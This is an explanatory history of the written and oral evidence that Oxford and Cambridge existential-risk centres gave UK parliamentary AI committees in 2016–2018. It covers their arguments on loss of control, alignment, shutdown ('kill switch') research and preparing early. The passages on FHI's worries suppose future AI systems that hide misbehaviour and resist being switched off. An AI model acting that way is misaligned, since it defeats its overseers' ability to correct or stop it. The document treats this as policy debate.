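# Existential-risk centres' evidence to the House of Lords AI committee, 2017–2018

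## The committee, its questions and the centres that answered

In June 2017 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, set up a select committee on artificial intelligence (AI). Select committees are groups of members from one chamber who take evidence on a subject and publish a report, to which the government replies. This one collected 223 written submissions and questioned 57 witnesses in 22 sessions. Its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, came out on 16 April 2018. It deals mostly with data, jobs, skills, health and the prospects of British technology companies.

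Evidence also came from researchers at three university centres. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge studied threats to humanity's survival. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), also based at Cambridge, studied where AI was heading. Researchers at all three thought that machines far more capable than those of 2017 might one day escape human control, and that governments ought to start preparing decades ahead.

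### What the centres were worried about

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", as quoted by the news site Phys.org in *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report* (2017). The definition covers more than extinction, because people might survive and still permanently lose most of what their future could have held. Catastrophic risk is a looser term for harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity would recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be catastrophic but probably not existential.

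In April 2016 Huw Price explained two more terms to a committee of the House of Commons, the elected chamber, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Price, a Cambridge philosopher, co-founded CSER and directed CFI, but he wrote in a personal capacity. He described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence as an AGI that greatly exceeds human capacities. The AI of the time was narrow by comparison. AlphaGo, a program made by the London company DeepMind, had beaten a world champion at the board game Go a month earlier, but it could only play Go.

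Price took his argument from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In the 1960s Good tried to estimate the economic value of an "ultra-intelligent" machine. He noted that someone had put John Maynard Keynes's worth to the economy at 100 thousand million pounds, and guessed that the machine might be worth a million times as much, but he was uncertain whether that would be a gain or a loss. Price thought that fifty years of progress had left this question as uncertain as ever but had made the incentives much clearer, because each step towards high-level machine intelligence is worth a great deal to companies and security services. By default they will keep taking those steps, whether or not anyone has answered Good's question. Turing had written in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. This prospect is usually called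 loss of control, which means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

As an argument for alarm, this is incomplete because it describes where AI is heading without giving a date or estimating how likely the bad outcome is. Price acknowledged this. He wrote that a timeline was hard to predict because it might depend on an unknown number of conceptual advances, and that about the impact of AGI "we know little more than Good". He concluded only that government should watch the field continuously and not put the question off to another decade because it seemed too hard or too much like science fiction.

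### Three centres, closely related

FHI was the oldest of the three. Bostrom founded it in 2005, at first for three years, with money from the benefactor James Martin. Sandberg (2024), one of its researchers, describes in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* a small group that spent its early years largely on the ethics of human enhancement, the use of technology to improve human abilities. Its focus shifted to AI partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which sold very well in 2014 and brought the institute a good deal more money. By then FHI had hired two technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe arrived to start a programme on the governance of AI, because the institute had come to think that a technical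 solution would be of little use if the people building AI did not adopt it. FHI was therefore only beginning to staff its AI policy work properly when the Lords began their inquiry. It closed on 16 April 2024, six years after the Lords report came out.

Price founded CSER in 2012 with the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees, who was a member of the House of Lords as Lord Rees of Ludlow. Its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been FHI's administrator. In later evidence to another Lords committee, *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues described the centre's purpose as studying and mitigating risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. These risks include AI and engineered diseases.

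CFI opened in 2016 with a grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a research charity, and had partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. Price was its director and Stephen Cave its executive director. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's web page on the 2017 submissions, *Lords AI Committee written evidence*, calls CFI a "sister organisation" and credits staff at each Cambridge centre with helping on the other's submission.

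Price had helped to found one centre and ran another, Ó hÉigeartaigh had moved from Oxford to Cambridge, and FHI was involved in CFI. Given these connections, the three centres represented one school of thought, and it would have been a mistake to count their agreement as three independent judgments. But there was hardly anyone else to ask. An FHI researcher told MPs in 2016 that he knew of no other academic centres in the world looking at these questions.

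FHI spent time on parliamentary committees partly because the Oxford Martin School, which paid for most of FHI's first decade, expected its institutes to be able to answer "so what?" and was willing to support policy outreach. The subject also gave FHI a reason to work with governments. A country that reduces a global risk bears the cost but shares the benefit with everybody else, so no country has enough reason to act alone. Farquhar, Halstead and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Existential Risk* that overcoming such obstacles would take creative solutions to collective action problems and shared political will. Their report came from the Global Priorities Project, a joint venture of FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism that worked on how governments should set priorities.

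### The Commons inquiry of 2016

The centres had already submitted evidence to MPs. In March 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI, for which it eventually received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses. FHI, CSER and the Global Priorities Project made a joint submission with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the same risks, and Price wrote separately.

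The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the transcript of a hearing on 24 May, records how one parliamentary committee discussed the subject at the time. Nicola Blackwood, the chair, opened by quoting Elon Musk's remark about "summoning the demon". The MP Graham Stringer half apologised before asking the first panel, three professors and the head of a robotics centre, "the 'Terminator' question", whether AI might get out of control as it does in the film. Rob Buckingham, the robotics director, replied that too much science fiction would distract from jobs and growth. Nick Jennings, who spoke for the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, said that "no one in this room would be troubled by that during their lifetime". When Stringer pressed them on the more distant future, Philip Nelson, who chaired the research councils, answered that the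 future is notoriously difficult to predict, and that using the technology well and regulating it properly would prevent such scenarios.

None of the four gave a reason to think that very capable machines would be easy to control if they did arrive. Jennings argued that nobody knew how to build one, so they would not arrive soon.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at FHI, sat on the second panel with Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that works against harmful weapons. Blackwood asked him how close general-purpose machines were. He said it was extremely hard to be confident, but cited several surveys of people working on AI. The average expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050, with perhaps a 10% chance of it arriving in the 2020s. He noted that people who choose to work in a field may be optimists about it, but he thought they knew the technology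 better than outsiders did. His answer was very different from Jennings's, and the MPs did not ask either man to explain the difference.

He advised Parliament not to try to settle the long-term questions yet, because it was too early. But since rules tend to stick once made, he thought those written for the next few years should be able to survive "quite radical improvements" in what the systems could do. He suggested the principle that machines might take small decisions alone, while a human should be meaningfully involved in important ones. On weapons, he thought the line might naturally be drawn at letting machines decide to kill, but he said the issue was complicated and he was not sure.

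Blackwood asked about ways to verify that a learning system would do what its makers said it would, and whether such research was premature. Cotton-Barratt replied that for most technologies it would be, because research on how to manage a machine gets easier as the machine gets closer to being built and there is something to work with. He made an exception for AI only because its effects might be so extreme. The case for early work therefore depends heavily on the size of the stakes, and a listener who doubted the stakes had little reason to accept it. He said that alignment, the problem of making sure that powerful systems act in line with human interests, might turn out to be easy or hard. Reasonable people thought both, but he did not think anyone should assume it was easy. He said government could help by paying for research.

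When an MP asked whether AI needed its own ethics council, he said that the data ethics council ministers were already planning was probably about right for the time being. This was weaker than the request in the joint written evidence for a "Warnock-Style" commission, named after the inquiry into the ethics of in vitro fertilisation that the philosopher Mary Warnock led in the early 1980s. That inquiry led to a dedicated regulator.

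The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published its conclusions in October 2016 as *Robotics and artificial intelligence*. The MPs gave AGI one paragraph in the introduction, which describes a continuing debate about when such a machine might arrive and whether it is possible at all, and quotes Stephen Hawking and others on the danger of dismissing the idea as science fiction. That paragraph omits Cotton-Barratt's dates. The chapter on ethics and law draws on him quite heavily, covering the opacity of AlphaGo's play, the need for "meaningful transparency", medical privacy, and Britain's "intellectual leadership" in thinking about AI. It leaves out alignment and his advice that rules should survive large jumps in capability. The chapter also mentions work by DeepMind and Oxford academics on a "kill switch", a way to interrupt an AI system without the system learning to avoid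 the interruption. The Oxford contributor was FHI's Stuart Armstrong, whom the MPs did not name.

The MPs kept the parts of Cotton-Barratt's testimony that applied to existing systems and repeated his compliment to British research in their own conclusions. They also recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science, citing the joint evidence on a Warnock-style body and a similar proposal from the innovation charity Nesta. The commission would set out principles for AI and advise ministers on "any regulation required on limits to its progression", a phrase that goes further than anything Cotton-Barratt had said in oral evidence.

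This was close to what Price had wanted, except that the MPs proposed a general brief, covering "recent and potential developments". Price had asked for a standing body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser with an explicit focus on the long term, because he expected long-term issues to lose out to short-term ones in any body with a general brief. The government had responded by January 2017, when the British Academy (2017) published a welcome for its signal that ministers would draw on outside expertise. No Commission on Artificial Intelligence existed when the Lords took up the subject that summer.

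### How the Lords committee worked

Unlike the permanent Commons committee that heard Cotton-Barratt, the Lords committee was what the House then called an ad hoc committee, which takes one topic, reports and disbands. Lords of the Blog's *Examining polling citizenship artificial intelligence playing to the strengths of the House* (2017) explains that members suggest topics, a Liaison Committee picks a few, and the whole House agrees the list. The list for the 2017–18 session included AI, citizenship, political polling and a review of an Act on the countryside. Peers debated the plan in April 2017, and after a general election the new Parliament appointed the committee on 29 June.

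The motion, which Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th June 2017* (2017) reproduces from the official record, gave the committee the usual powers to appoint specialist advisers, to send for people, papers and records, and to travel within the United Kingdom. The committee could not change the law or oblige a minister to accept its recommendations. It ceased to exist on the day its report came out, so it could not follow up its own work or challenge an inadequate reply from the government.

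On paper this was a better audience for the centres than the Commons had been. Peers do not face elections, and a witness to the Lords Liaison Committee, in a transcript from UK Parliament, argued that they can take a longer view than MPs and handle ethical questions that are awkward for an elected chamber. The subject was also in the air at Westminster. On 19 July 2017, the very day the Lords committee asked for evidence, Rees chaired a meeting in Parliament on the question "How do we make AI safe for humans?". According to the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, the speakers included Bostrom and Shahar Avin of CSER. (An all-party parliamentary group, or APPG, is an informal club of members with a shared interest and has no official powers.)

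The committee had thirteen members. Its chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, was a Liberal Democrat and a lawyer who was already active in the all-party group on AI. APPG AI's *Governance, Social and Organisational Perspective for AI* (2017) records that he chaired the group's meeting on AI governance in September 2017, during the Lords inquiry. Viscount Ridley, a Conservative, is better known as the science writer Matt Ridley, whose book *The Rational Optimist* argues that people habitually overrate the dangers ahead. Lord Giddens, the sociologist Anthony Giddens, was a Labour peer and a former director of the London School of Economics. The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, held one of the Church of England's seats in the Lords. Others came from broadcasting, film and business, and none of the thirteen was an AI researcher. A clerk, a policy analyst and an assistant supported the committee.

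The House had given the committee until 31 March 2018, which left about nine months. Members visited DeepMind in September and Cambridge in November, and heard witnesses through the autumn. In a Lords debate in November 2018, seven months after the report came out, Clement-Jones called the period intensive and remarked on the "high degree of unanimity" among the members (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 19th November 2018*, 2018).

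### Eleven questions

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Call for evidence* (2017) set eleven questions. In shortened form they were:

1. What is the current state of AI, what has contributed to it, and how is it likely to develop over the next 5, 10 and 20 years?
2. Does AI deserve the current level of excitement?
3. How can the public best prepare for wider use of AI, for instance in jobs, education, democracy, cyber security and privacy?
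4. Who is gaining most and least from AI and data, and what would reduce the disparities?
5. Should anyone try to improve public understanding of AI, and how?
6. Which sectors stand to benefit, and which do not?
7. What should be done about the data monopolies of large corporations, and how can data serve the public good?
8. What are the ethical implications of AI, for instance for privacy, consent, safety, diversity and democracy, and how can society resolve the negative ones?
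9. When is a relative lack of transparency ("black boxing") acceptable, and when is it not?
10. What role should the government take, should it regulate AI, and if so how?
11. What can Britain learn from other countries and international organisations?

None of these questions is about catastrophic or existential risk, and none contains the words AGI, superintelligence or control. Anyone who wanted to raise these subjects had to do so under another heading. Question 8 was the most natural place because "safety" was one of its five examples, though alongside the other four it seems to refer more to product safety than to human survival. Any proposal for regulation, research funding or a new public body could go under Question 10. Question 9 was also a possible place, because Cotton-Barratt had told MPs that people would need to see how advanced systems reach their decisions before trusting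 them with autonomy.

Question 1 invited forecasts of how AI was "likely" to develop over the next 20 years, to 2037. The surveys that Cotton-Barratt had quoted put the even-odds date for human-level AI slightly later, between 2040 and 2050, so a respondent giving a best guess could leave out AGI and still be in line with the average expert. But the same experts gave it a 10% chance of arriving by the end of the 2020s, so a respondent considering less likely outcomes had to include it. The centres took this second approach because they saw a one-in-ten chance of something enormous as a reason to act. A question about what was "likely" did not obviously call for discussion of such a chance.

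The instructions also suited respondents who worked with existing technology. The committee wanted "pragmatic solutions" and asked for practical examples where possible. A hospital trust or a bank could take those from its recent work. People writing about a machine that nobody had built could offer surveys, analogies and arguments, and had to turn them into something a department might do. The first page of the document states that responses must not exceed six sides of A4, but a later passage describes six pages as "strongly preferred", with a one-page summary for anything longer. Six pages is plenty for an answer about skills or data, but tight for explaining an unfamiliar risk from the beginning, defending its plausibility and proposing a remedy.

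Nothing suggests that the committee meant to exclude the subject. UK Parliament's notice *Artificial Intelligence inquiry launched by House of Lords* referred to issues "in the present and the future". The call also asked respondents how they defined AI, so the centres could distinguish the narrow systems of 2017 from the general ones they feared. The peers probably asked about what was on their minds and in the newspapers, and superintelligence was not prominent among those concerns.

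The deadline was 6 September, seven weeks after the call for evidence. By October the committee had received 207 pieces of evidence from companies, academics and private individuals, including a handful from Oxford and Cambridge.

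## What the Oxford and Cambridge centres wrote

The three centres supplied seven of the 223 pieces of written evidence. FHI sent AIC0103, a group led by CSER's Simon Beard sent AIC0150, and CFI sent AIC0182. CFI later added four more, AIC0236 to AIC0239, two of them jointly with CSER. These four probably arrived after October 2017, judging by their high numbers.

In 2016, Oxford and Cambridge had made a joint submission with two other groups, but this time they wrote separately. Neither of the other groups appears in the witness list that the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence printed with its report. Each submission was limited to six pages, so, whether or not the centres planned it, their three submissions gave them up to eighteen pages for an unfamiliar subject. But a busy reader could now read one and miss the others.

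The evidence first became public on 11 October 2017, when the committee released 200 items, according to AI Business' *UK House of Lords AI Committee Releases Massive Bank of Statements* (2017). The collected edition, the House of Lords' *Written evidence volume* (2018), came out on 18 April 2018, two days after the report. At least some members had read submissions by the first hearing, on 10 October 2017. The transcript in the House of Lords' *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* shows Viscount Ridley reminding the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge that he had written in his evidence that there had been essentially no progress in general AI.

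### FHI: long-term safety and the common good

FHI submitted its evidence as an institution. The committee credited no individual author and marked Bostrom in the witness list as having given only oral evidence.

In *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a comment on the Lords report, the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network wrote that FHI's submission was "explicit about long-term AI safety concerns" and offered to support policy thinking on the issue. The think tank did not quote the submission, but contrasted it with Bostrom's appearance before the committee, where in its view he "didn't go into the risks".

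The University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study on the influence of FHI's work, credits Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with clarifying what he called the control problem, which is how to make sure that a superintelligent machine benefits people and does not harm them. The argument starts from the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an agent's capability and its goals are independent of each other. If that is right, a machine's makers cannot count on it becoming kinder as it becomes more capable, and have to get its goals right on purpose. One way is to have the machine learn what people value, and FHI researchers had studied the limits of that method. Another safeguard is to keep the ability to interrupt the machine, which was the aim of the "kill switch" research that Stuart Armstrong did with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. Bostrom also raised a political difficulty, that countries or companies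 racing to build powerful AI have less reason to spend time on these precautions.

Each step is open to doubt. The orthogonality thesis concerns whether a machine with bad goals is possible, not how likely it is. People train real systems on human language and behaviour and discard the ones that misbehave, which might make harmful goals rare. FHI would reply that this works only while people can still see the misbehaviour and switch the system off. It was worried about machines whose misbehaviour people could not see and which they could not switch off. The dispute was unresolved in 2017, and a six-page submission was unlikely to settle it.

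On timing, FHI could draw on a large survey of AI researchers published in 2017, which two of its own staff, Allan Dafoe and Owain Evans, had helped to write. The Entrepreneurs Network cited its results against the Lords. On average the researchers expected AI to outperform people at these tasks by these dates:

| Task | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Translating languages | 2024 |
| Writing high-school essays | 2026 |
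| Driving a truck | 2027 |
| Working in retail | 2031 |
| Writing a bestselling book | 2049 |
| Working as a surgeon | 2053 |

The researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years, or by about 2062. Cotton-Barratt had quoted earlier surveys to MPs that put the date between 2040 and 2050. Different groups of researchers, asked differently worded questions, gave answers more than a decade apart, so the dates are best read as evidence of wide disagreement. The forecasts can also be too late. Chatbots were writing passable school essays by the end of 2022, more than three years earlier than forecast. The think tank cited the dates to counter the view that the subject was fantasy, and none of them supports that view.

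FHI's offer of help was modest, but only the government could have accepted it. The Lords committee was temporary and had already ceased to exist when The Entrepreneurs Network urged the Lords to follow up the offer.

The more ambitious proposal was that Britain should commit itself to developing AI for the common good. Bostrom explained why on 10 October, answering a question about ethics and regulation from the Bishop of Oxford. According to the House of Lords transcript, he said many of the people building the technology wanted to be responsible but were unclear what that meant, and were not mainly trying to maximise their income or give their country a military edge. He thought it "might not be too early" to describe how advanced AI could serve everyone and to start building in a commitment to that, though he was not asking for a law the following year. The commitment would be that the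 arrival of machine intelligence should be "bigger than just something that will benefit one corporation or even one nation".

There is good reason to make such a promise early, while nobody knows which company or country will come out ahead and each has something to gain from an agreement to share and little to lose. Once one is clearly in front, sharing would mean giving up benefits it expects to win. The promise might also reduce the danger, since a competitor who will share in the benefits anyway has less reason to cut corners to be first.

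As a policy, though, it was thin. A British declaration would not bind an American company or the Chinese government, and Bostrom did not explain how it would bind Britain. It also did not fit well with an inquiry concerned with how the country could profit from AI. At the same hearing, Bostrom said that Britain risked losing its lead unless it matched the efforts of governments that treated AI as a national priority. The two pieces of advice are compatible, because a country can lead and then share, but a minister would probably find the advice about keeping its lead much easier to act on.

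FHI researchers later proposed a mechanism in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The University of Oxford traces the idea to *Superintelligence*. The proposal gave the common good a more definite meaning than it had in 2017, although it put the duty on companies and left the state's role open.

FHI may also have asked for other things. In its case study, the University of Oxford links the written evidence and Bostrom's testimony to two of the committee's recommendations, one for more PhD places in AI and one for having research grant applicants consider misuse. This suggests that FHI had raised research funding and misuse with the committee, but it is weak evidence of what the institute wrote. Oxford compiled the case study for a national exercise that rewards universities for showing influence,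 and did not quote the submission. Several other witnesses also wanted more PhD places.

### CSER: benefits, catastrophe and government

The witness list names Beard, Shahar Avin, Martina Kunz, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Andrew Ware for AIC0150. *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017), the summary that CSER published on 20 October, names Beard as the submitter and lists the other four as contributors, along with Haydn Belfield. Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Belfield worked at CSER, Kunz at CFI and Ware at the University of New Hampshire. Because the committee filed the evidence under personal names, the only submissions listed under CSER are the two later ones it shared with CFI.

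The group answered Questions 4, 8 and 10 of the committee's eleven questions, but not Question 1, on future development. Beard outlines the argument of each answer but omits the detailed recommendations.

The opening part answers the committee's Question 4, about who gains and who loses from AI. The group argued that when the committee weighed up AI's potential, the distribution of the benefits should be a primary concern along with their size. Distribution also matters when judging existential risk. If AI brings great wealth to a few companies and a small chance of disaster to everyone, comparing only the total expected gains and losses will conceal the fact that most people are bearing a risk for somebody else's profit.

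Bostrom's common-good proposal rests on a similar concern. In both cases the centres used a question any politician would recognise, who gets the money, to introduce the long-term problem. This was a sensible choice because the committee had asked about disparities but not about extinction.

The middle part, under Question 8, covers the catastrophic risk that future advances in AI could pose. The question was about ethics, and the group stretched it, though fairly, because a technology that could cause a catastrophe plainly has ethical implications. The drawback was that the submission's most serious claim appeared under the same heading as a great deal of evidence about personal data.

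Beard chose the word "catastrophic" for the summary and did not use "existential" or "extinction", except in the centre's name. This widened the claim, because a sceptic can reject the idea that a machine could end humanity and still accept that an AI failure in a power grid or a weapons system could kill a great many people. But the milder word does not convey the permanence of the loss the centres feared most. A committee told only about catastrophes could reasonably group AI with floods and cyberattacks, for which governments already have departments.

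In the last of the three parts, under Question 10, the group discussed how governments might intervene to reduce the risks and how intervention could instead make the problem worse. It called this the governance challenge. This part is the most interesting for a committee about to give advice, because it acknowledges that government action could be a mistake even if the danger is real.

A state can do harm by joining a race to build AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin and Kunz, three of the five listed authors, told members in November that they feared an arms race or a new Cold War over AI. A government that responded to talk of powerful machines by trying to build them first would add to that danger. A state can also do harm by regulating too early and too rigidly. DeepMind, which the committee visited in September, worried that premature rules would hold back research. The company has an obvious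 interest in that view, but such rules are also a problem for safety, because rules written for one kind of system can fail to cover the next, and strict rules in one country can send the work to a laxer one. Cotton-Barratt had told MPs that rules tend to stay in place once made.

AIC0150 can be read as a warning about the side effects of control more than a demand for it, which makes a minister's job harder. It favours measures a government can reverse, such as funding research or hiring people who understand the technology, over measures that commit the government to a particular guess about the future.

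### CFI and the neighbouring groups

Stephen Cave wrote most of CFI's main submission, AIC0182, as Beard notes. CSER's page does not describe what Cave argued, but the work CFI showed the committee that autumn indicates its priorities fairly clearly. According to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, when members visited on 16 November, Price told them that CFI supported ten projects and had to cover both short-term and long-term issues. The presentations that followed were on trust and transparency, stories about AI, malicious use, and the kinds of intelligence found in nature. None was mainly about loss of control, and CSER staff gave the one on malicious use.

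So CFI spent most of its time with the committee on nearer-term questions, even though its director had asked MPs only the year before for a standing body explicitly focused on the long term. This was not necessarily a change of mind. CFI had a broader purpose than its sister centre, and because staff at each helped with the other's submission, Cave had little reason to repeat what Beard's group was already writing about catastrophe. But CFI was the centre whose offices the peers visited, and they could have come away thinking that researchers on AI's future were chiefly concerned with explaining algorithms and catching hackers.

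The four extra submissions probably grew out of that visit, which included four presentations. Some of those involved, including Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Beard and Belfield, also co-wrote a report on the malicious use of AI, published in February 2018.

A few other names in the witness list suggest an interest in very capable machines. The AI Initiative of the Future Society, based at Harvard's Kennedy School, sent AIC0209, and AGISI.org, which has AGI in its name, sent AIC0184. The Economic Singularity Supper Club sent AIC0058. Its name refers to a time when machines take over most paid work, which is a worry about jobs and incomes more than about survival. Future Advocacy, a campaigning think tank, sent AIC0121, and its chief executive, Olly Buston, also appeared as a witness. These names don't prove that the groups wrote about catastrophe, and none of the four was among the signatories of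 the 2016 joint evidence. Even if all four did raise the subject, it would have appeared in around a dozen of the 223 submissions.

Some other submissions rejected concerns about existential risk outright. In *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords* (Wallace, 2017), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told the committee that there was little to no evidence for fears of human extinction or enslavement.

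### Where Oxford and Cambridge differed

FHI and CSER differed mostly in emphasis. FHI was open about long-term safety, and Bostrom's writing on extinction was easy to find for anyone who looked up the institute. Beard's group at CSER named catastrophe plainly but put it second, after the distribution of benefits. CFI is harder to place, though the work it presented in November was the furthest from existential risk.

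CSER's summary gives no dates, referring only to "future advances". This protected its argument from the most common objection, that the forecasts were guesswork, but a minister could not tell from it whether the matter belonged in this year's budget or one a generation later. FHI had more figures because of the survey, but the even-odds date was about 45 years away, which could be used as a reason to postpone the subject.

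The two centres asked little of government. FHI offered advice and wanted a public commitment to shared benefits. CSER wanted the committee to consider distribution and the effects of intervention before recommending any. Broadly, both asked for less than the centres' researchers had in 2016, when they asked MPs for new public bodies.

Bostrom, FHI's director, took the mainstream view on regulation. Wooldridge told the committee on 10 October that he did not want a general AI law and would look at particular areas, such as healthcare and data protection. The House of Lords transcript shows that when the chairman asked Bostrom whether he agreed, he said yes before turning to the common good. CSER treated the question as open and thought the answer depended on how the government went about it. The people most worried about AI were therefore not asking Parliament to restrain it in 2017, which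 made their evidence easy to accept politely. The committee could also reject general regulation without answering the centres' arguments, since no centre had made regulation the test of whether the committee was taking the danger seriously.

### Preparing before the danger is close

All this evidence depends on the same argument, that governments should start preparing for very powerful AI while it is still far off. Price and Cotton-Barratt had put versions of it to MPs, and Bostrom's "might not be too early" was a cautious one.

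The argument is about lead times. Suppose that preparation takes *L* years, and write *F*(*t*) for the chance that dangerous machines exist by year *t*. A government that starts in year *s* will be ready in year *s* + *L*, so its chance of being caught out is *F*(*s* + *L*). If it waits another *d* years, the chance rises to *F*(*s* + *d* + *L*). Waiting makes sense only if it saves more than it costs, and the expected cost is

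[*F*(*s* + *d* + *L*) − *F*(*s* + *L*)] × *H*,

where *H* is the harm that preparation would have prevented. On the other side of the scale are the money and attention saved, together with the mistakes avoided by acting later on better information.

The surveys Cotton-Barratt quoted can be used to illustrate roughly how much a delay in preparing would matter. They gave human-level AI about a 10% chance of arriving by the end of the 2020s and a 50% chance by around 2045. If the probability rises evenly between those dates and preparation takes ten years, a government that began in 2017 would be ready in 2027, with just under a 10% chance that human-level AI had arrived first. A government that began in 2027 would be ready in 2037, and the chance would be about 30%, some 20 percentage points higher. If the 50% date is instead 2062, as in the 2017 survey, and the 10% starting point stays the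 same, the delay would add about 10 percentage points.

These numbers are only as reliable as the surveys behind them, and human-level AI would not necessarily lead to loss of control. The centres' argument also required it to be reasonably likely that alignment would be difficult, and Cotton-Barratt had said that reasonable people disagreed about this. For someone who put the chance at one in a thousand, the expected harm would shrink accordingly, and only a very large *H* could still justify concern. That reasoning is uncomfortable because a large enough imagined harm can justify spending on almost anything. The centres' case was stronger than that, since experts gave human-level AI a much higher chance of arriving, but the centres had no comparable measurement of how likely it was to lead to loss of control.

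They also assumed that early work is useful, which is the weakest part of their argument. Research on controlling a machine that does not exist may solve the wrong problem, and Cotton-Barratt had agreed that such research normally gets easier as the machine gets closer. The assumption is safer for some kinds of preparation. Training researchers takes years and is useful whatever the machines turn out to look like. A promise to share the benefits does not depend on technical details and, for the reason already given, may be possible to get only early on. But there are real advantages to waiting before writing detailed rules on how to build or test a system.

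Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath who also sent evidence to the committee, doubted that AI would bring the sudden change that makes early preparation seem so urgent. Writing about an event at which Bostrom had spoken after her, Bryson (2018) argued that AI is best seen as a gradient, because many separate jumps add up to a slope, and that gradual change is easier to predict locally. If she is right, a government can monitor progress and adjust as it goes, and it loses less by waiting. She granted that several gradients can interact to produce what is effectively a sudden step. The two sides therefore disagreed about how often that happens and how much warning there would be, and neither could settle the question in 2017.

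Both sides can find examples in history. The Entrepreneurs Network reminded the Lords that Ernest Rutherford, himself a peer, had dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, and that Lord Kelvin had thought heavier-than-air flight impossible eight years before the Wright brothers flew. But people remember such cases because the experts were wrong. The committee's own appendix on earlier AI policy has examples of the opposite kind. In the 1980s a Japanese programme to build intelligent computers caused great anxiety in Britain and America, but the committee judged it perhaps the least successful of that decade's national efforts. A peer who had read the appendix had some reason to think that alarm about AI regularly recurs and passes.

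Later events have fitted the centres' view of timing better than the expectation that the subject would stay remote. In December 2025 a government minister told Parliament that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and that Britain needed to be prepared for the risks (Lloyd, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The following month the government told the Lords that some experts believed AGI could arrive by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). If those experts are right, a government that began preparing in 2017 would have had thirteen years, and one that waited a decade would have three. Bryson's point has also partly held up, because progress came through a long run of visibly better systems, which gave governments plenty of warning. But a warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to prepare, and nobody in 2017 had worked out how long preparation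 would take.

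## What the centres said in person

Bostrom was the only person from the three centres to give oral evidence to the committee. He appeared at its first hearing, on 10 October 2017, with two computer scientists, Wendy Hall of Southampton and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. Hall was co-chairing a review of AI for the government. Wooldridge recalled on a University of Oxford web page that the committee had called him because of his written evidence. The session was meant to cover "big picture" issues, according to UK Parliament's *Academics and journalists give the 'big picture' on AI* (2017). Twelve of the thirteen members attended the session, which started at 3.45 pm and had to finish by 4.45.

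### Bostrom's answers

Lord Clement-Jones began by asking for the biggest opportunities and risks "over the coming decade", and turned to Bostrom first. According to the House of Lords transcript, Bostrom kept strictly to those ten years. He started with basic research, which might help explain how the human brain works, and then mentioned commercial uses such as better search results and better-targeted advertising. He said ten years might be long enough for self-driving cars to begin to affect society, though he found it hard to say. He saw surveillance as another obvious use, because AI can search huge collections of messages and voice recordings, and said China was already introducing facial recognition to monitor the public. He thought autonomous weapons might be another use. He added that the most exciting uses of a new general-purpose technology may emerge only once people start to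 play with it.

He did not say which of these were opportunities and which were risks. Hall said that most of his examples were "pretty negative" and pointed to the benefits for health.

Asked what was holding the technology back, Bostrom said that existing systems were good at recognising patterns but had very little common sense or real understanding of language. He said it was an open question how much that would change over the next decade.

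The conversation then moved to general AI without anyone from FHI raising it. Wooldridge told the members that it was not in sight, and Lord Giddens asked whether the obstacle was one of principle, citing the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagines a person in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook for matching Chinese characters so well that people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. The person understands nothing, and Searle concludes that a computer following rules understands nothing either. Giddens thought that grasping meaning required living in the real world and knowing human society thoroughly, and he could not see how AI would ever do that. Wooldridge suggested that Bostrom might have something to say, and the chairman told him, "Treat this as a seminar."

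Bostrom answered with the example of an apple. In an older program the letter A might stand for "apple", and the program could draw logical conclusions about A but could not have recognised an apple in front of it. A newer program learns what an apple looks like from many pictures, and a robot could connect that knowledge with picking one up. This deals with part of Giddens's objection because it ties the symbol to something outside the program. Searle's answer to this sort of reply is that pictures from a camera are just more symbols to the person in the room. Bostrom did not say whether machines built this way might match human beings, when that might happen or what would follow, and he did not challenge Wooldridge's view of general AI.

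In his next answer, he warned that when people see a robot demonstrate one task, they assume, perhaps quite wrongly, that it can do everything else a person capable of that task could do.

Viscount Ridley asked whether the government was doing enough. Bostrom described how Canada had responded when American companies hired away its leading university researchers. The Canadian government had put 125 million Canadian dollars into a national AI strategy, and a month later the new Vector Institute announced another 170 million from the federal and Ontario governments and about 30 companies. He said a senior academic could easily earn half a million dollars a year at a big technology company, so universities would need to do something different to keep such people.

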